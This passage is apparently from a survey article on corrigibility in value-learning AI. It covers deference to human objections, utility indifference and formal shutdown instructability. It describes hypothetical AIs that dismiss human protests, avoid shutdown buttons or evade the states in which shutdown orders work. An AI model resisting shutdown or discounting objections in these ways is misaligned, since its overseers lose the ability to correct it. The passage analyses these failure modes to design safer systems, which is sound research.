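Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about how bad the rule is likely to be. Russell told Astral Codex Ten that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out everything better. He added that if a slightly wrong goal gave people 99.9% of the possible utility, they would probably still be far better off than they could be alone. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more information isn't worth the effort of getting it, which can happen before it is certain. He expects that under any rule people can now state, the average of its remaining hypotheses would then be far from human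 values. He said that even a perfect rule would not make the AI accept shutdown, so people could not fix a line of code they had missed.

Russell's figure of 99.9% describes the result of optimising the wrong goal, so it holds only if the error does little harm. A goal can be wrong about a single state and still lead to a disaster, as the earlier railway junction example showed.

### When people object strongly

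Another reply is that a good Bayesian should take a strong objection as a sign that it has missed something. Suppose an agent has settled on a goal when frightened people try to switch it off. Under its hypotheses, the probability of this reaction was 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. If the agent had also allowed a one-in-a-million chance that its hypotheses were incomplete, and this reaction would be almost certain in that case, the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 that something is missing. The agent should then look for new hypotheses and ask people about them. Supporters of this argument think an agent would keep deferring to people unless they kept making unreasonable demands.

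But the objection has to surprise the agent. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they don't like to admit they enjoy something so plain. If it expects a protest 90% of the time even when it is right, ten independent protests together carry only about 1.5 bits of surprise.

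A surprised agent can also add a hypothesis, update on the objection and trust its new conclusion. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that its reasoning will still be wrong after it has considered everything people can tell it. This belief doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Lazarski and Fisac expect a robot would typically lose confidence and stop acting if it saw a person do something very unlikely under every goal it considers. Updating alone would not produce this response, so designers would have to build it in.

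### Shutdown that does not depend on learning

Carey also considers a robot hard-coded to obey shutdown orders. The human can order the safe action first and then, if the robot takes the risky path, order it to shut down. This strategy is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the states in which shutdown orders work if it can.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large enough, even a working robot shuts itself down, and people get nothing from it. Under a proposal called utility indifference, the reward equals the utility the robot expects from continuing to run. In a simple version, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly lower its utility, but avoids the button if doing so would slightly raise it, for instance because it can use the button's parts for something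 else.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being correct. The module would override the robot's other decisions. Even when much of the rest of the robot's design is wrong, the robot should have no incentive to damage or evade the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not provide one.

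Later work treats acceptance of shutdown more formally. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define shutdown instructability and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and avoids harm to the user. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent separate utilities for deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The agent ranks them strictly, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Such an agent has a reason to obey even when it has nothing left to learn, but it could still fail if, like Carey's robot, it confused shutting down with another action.
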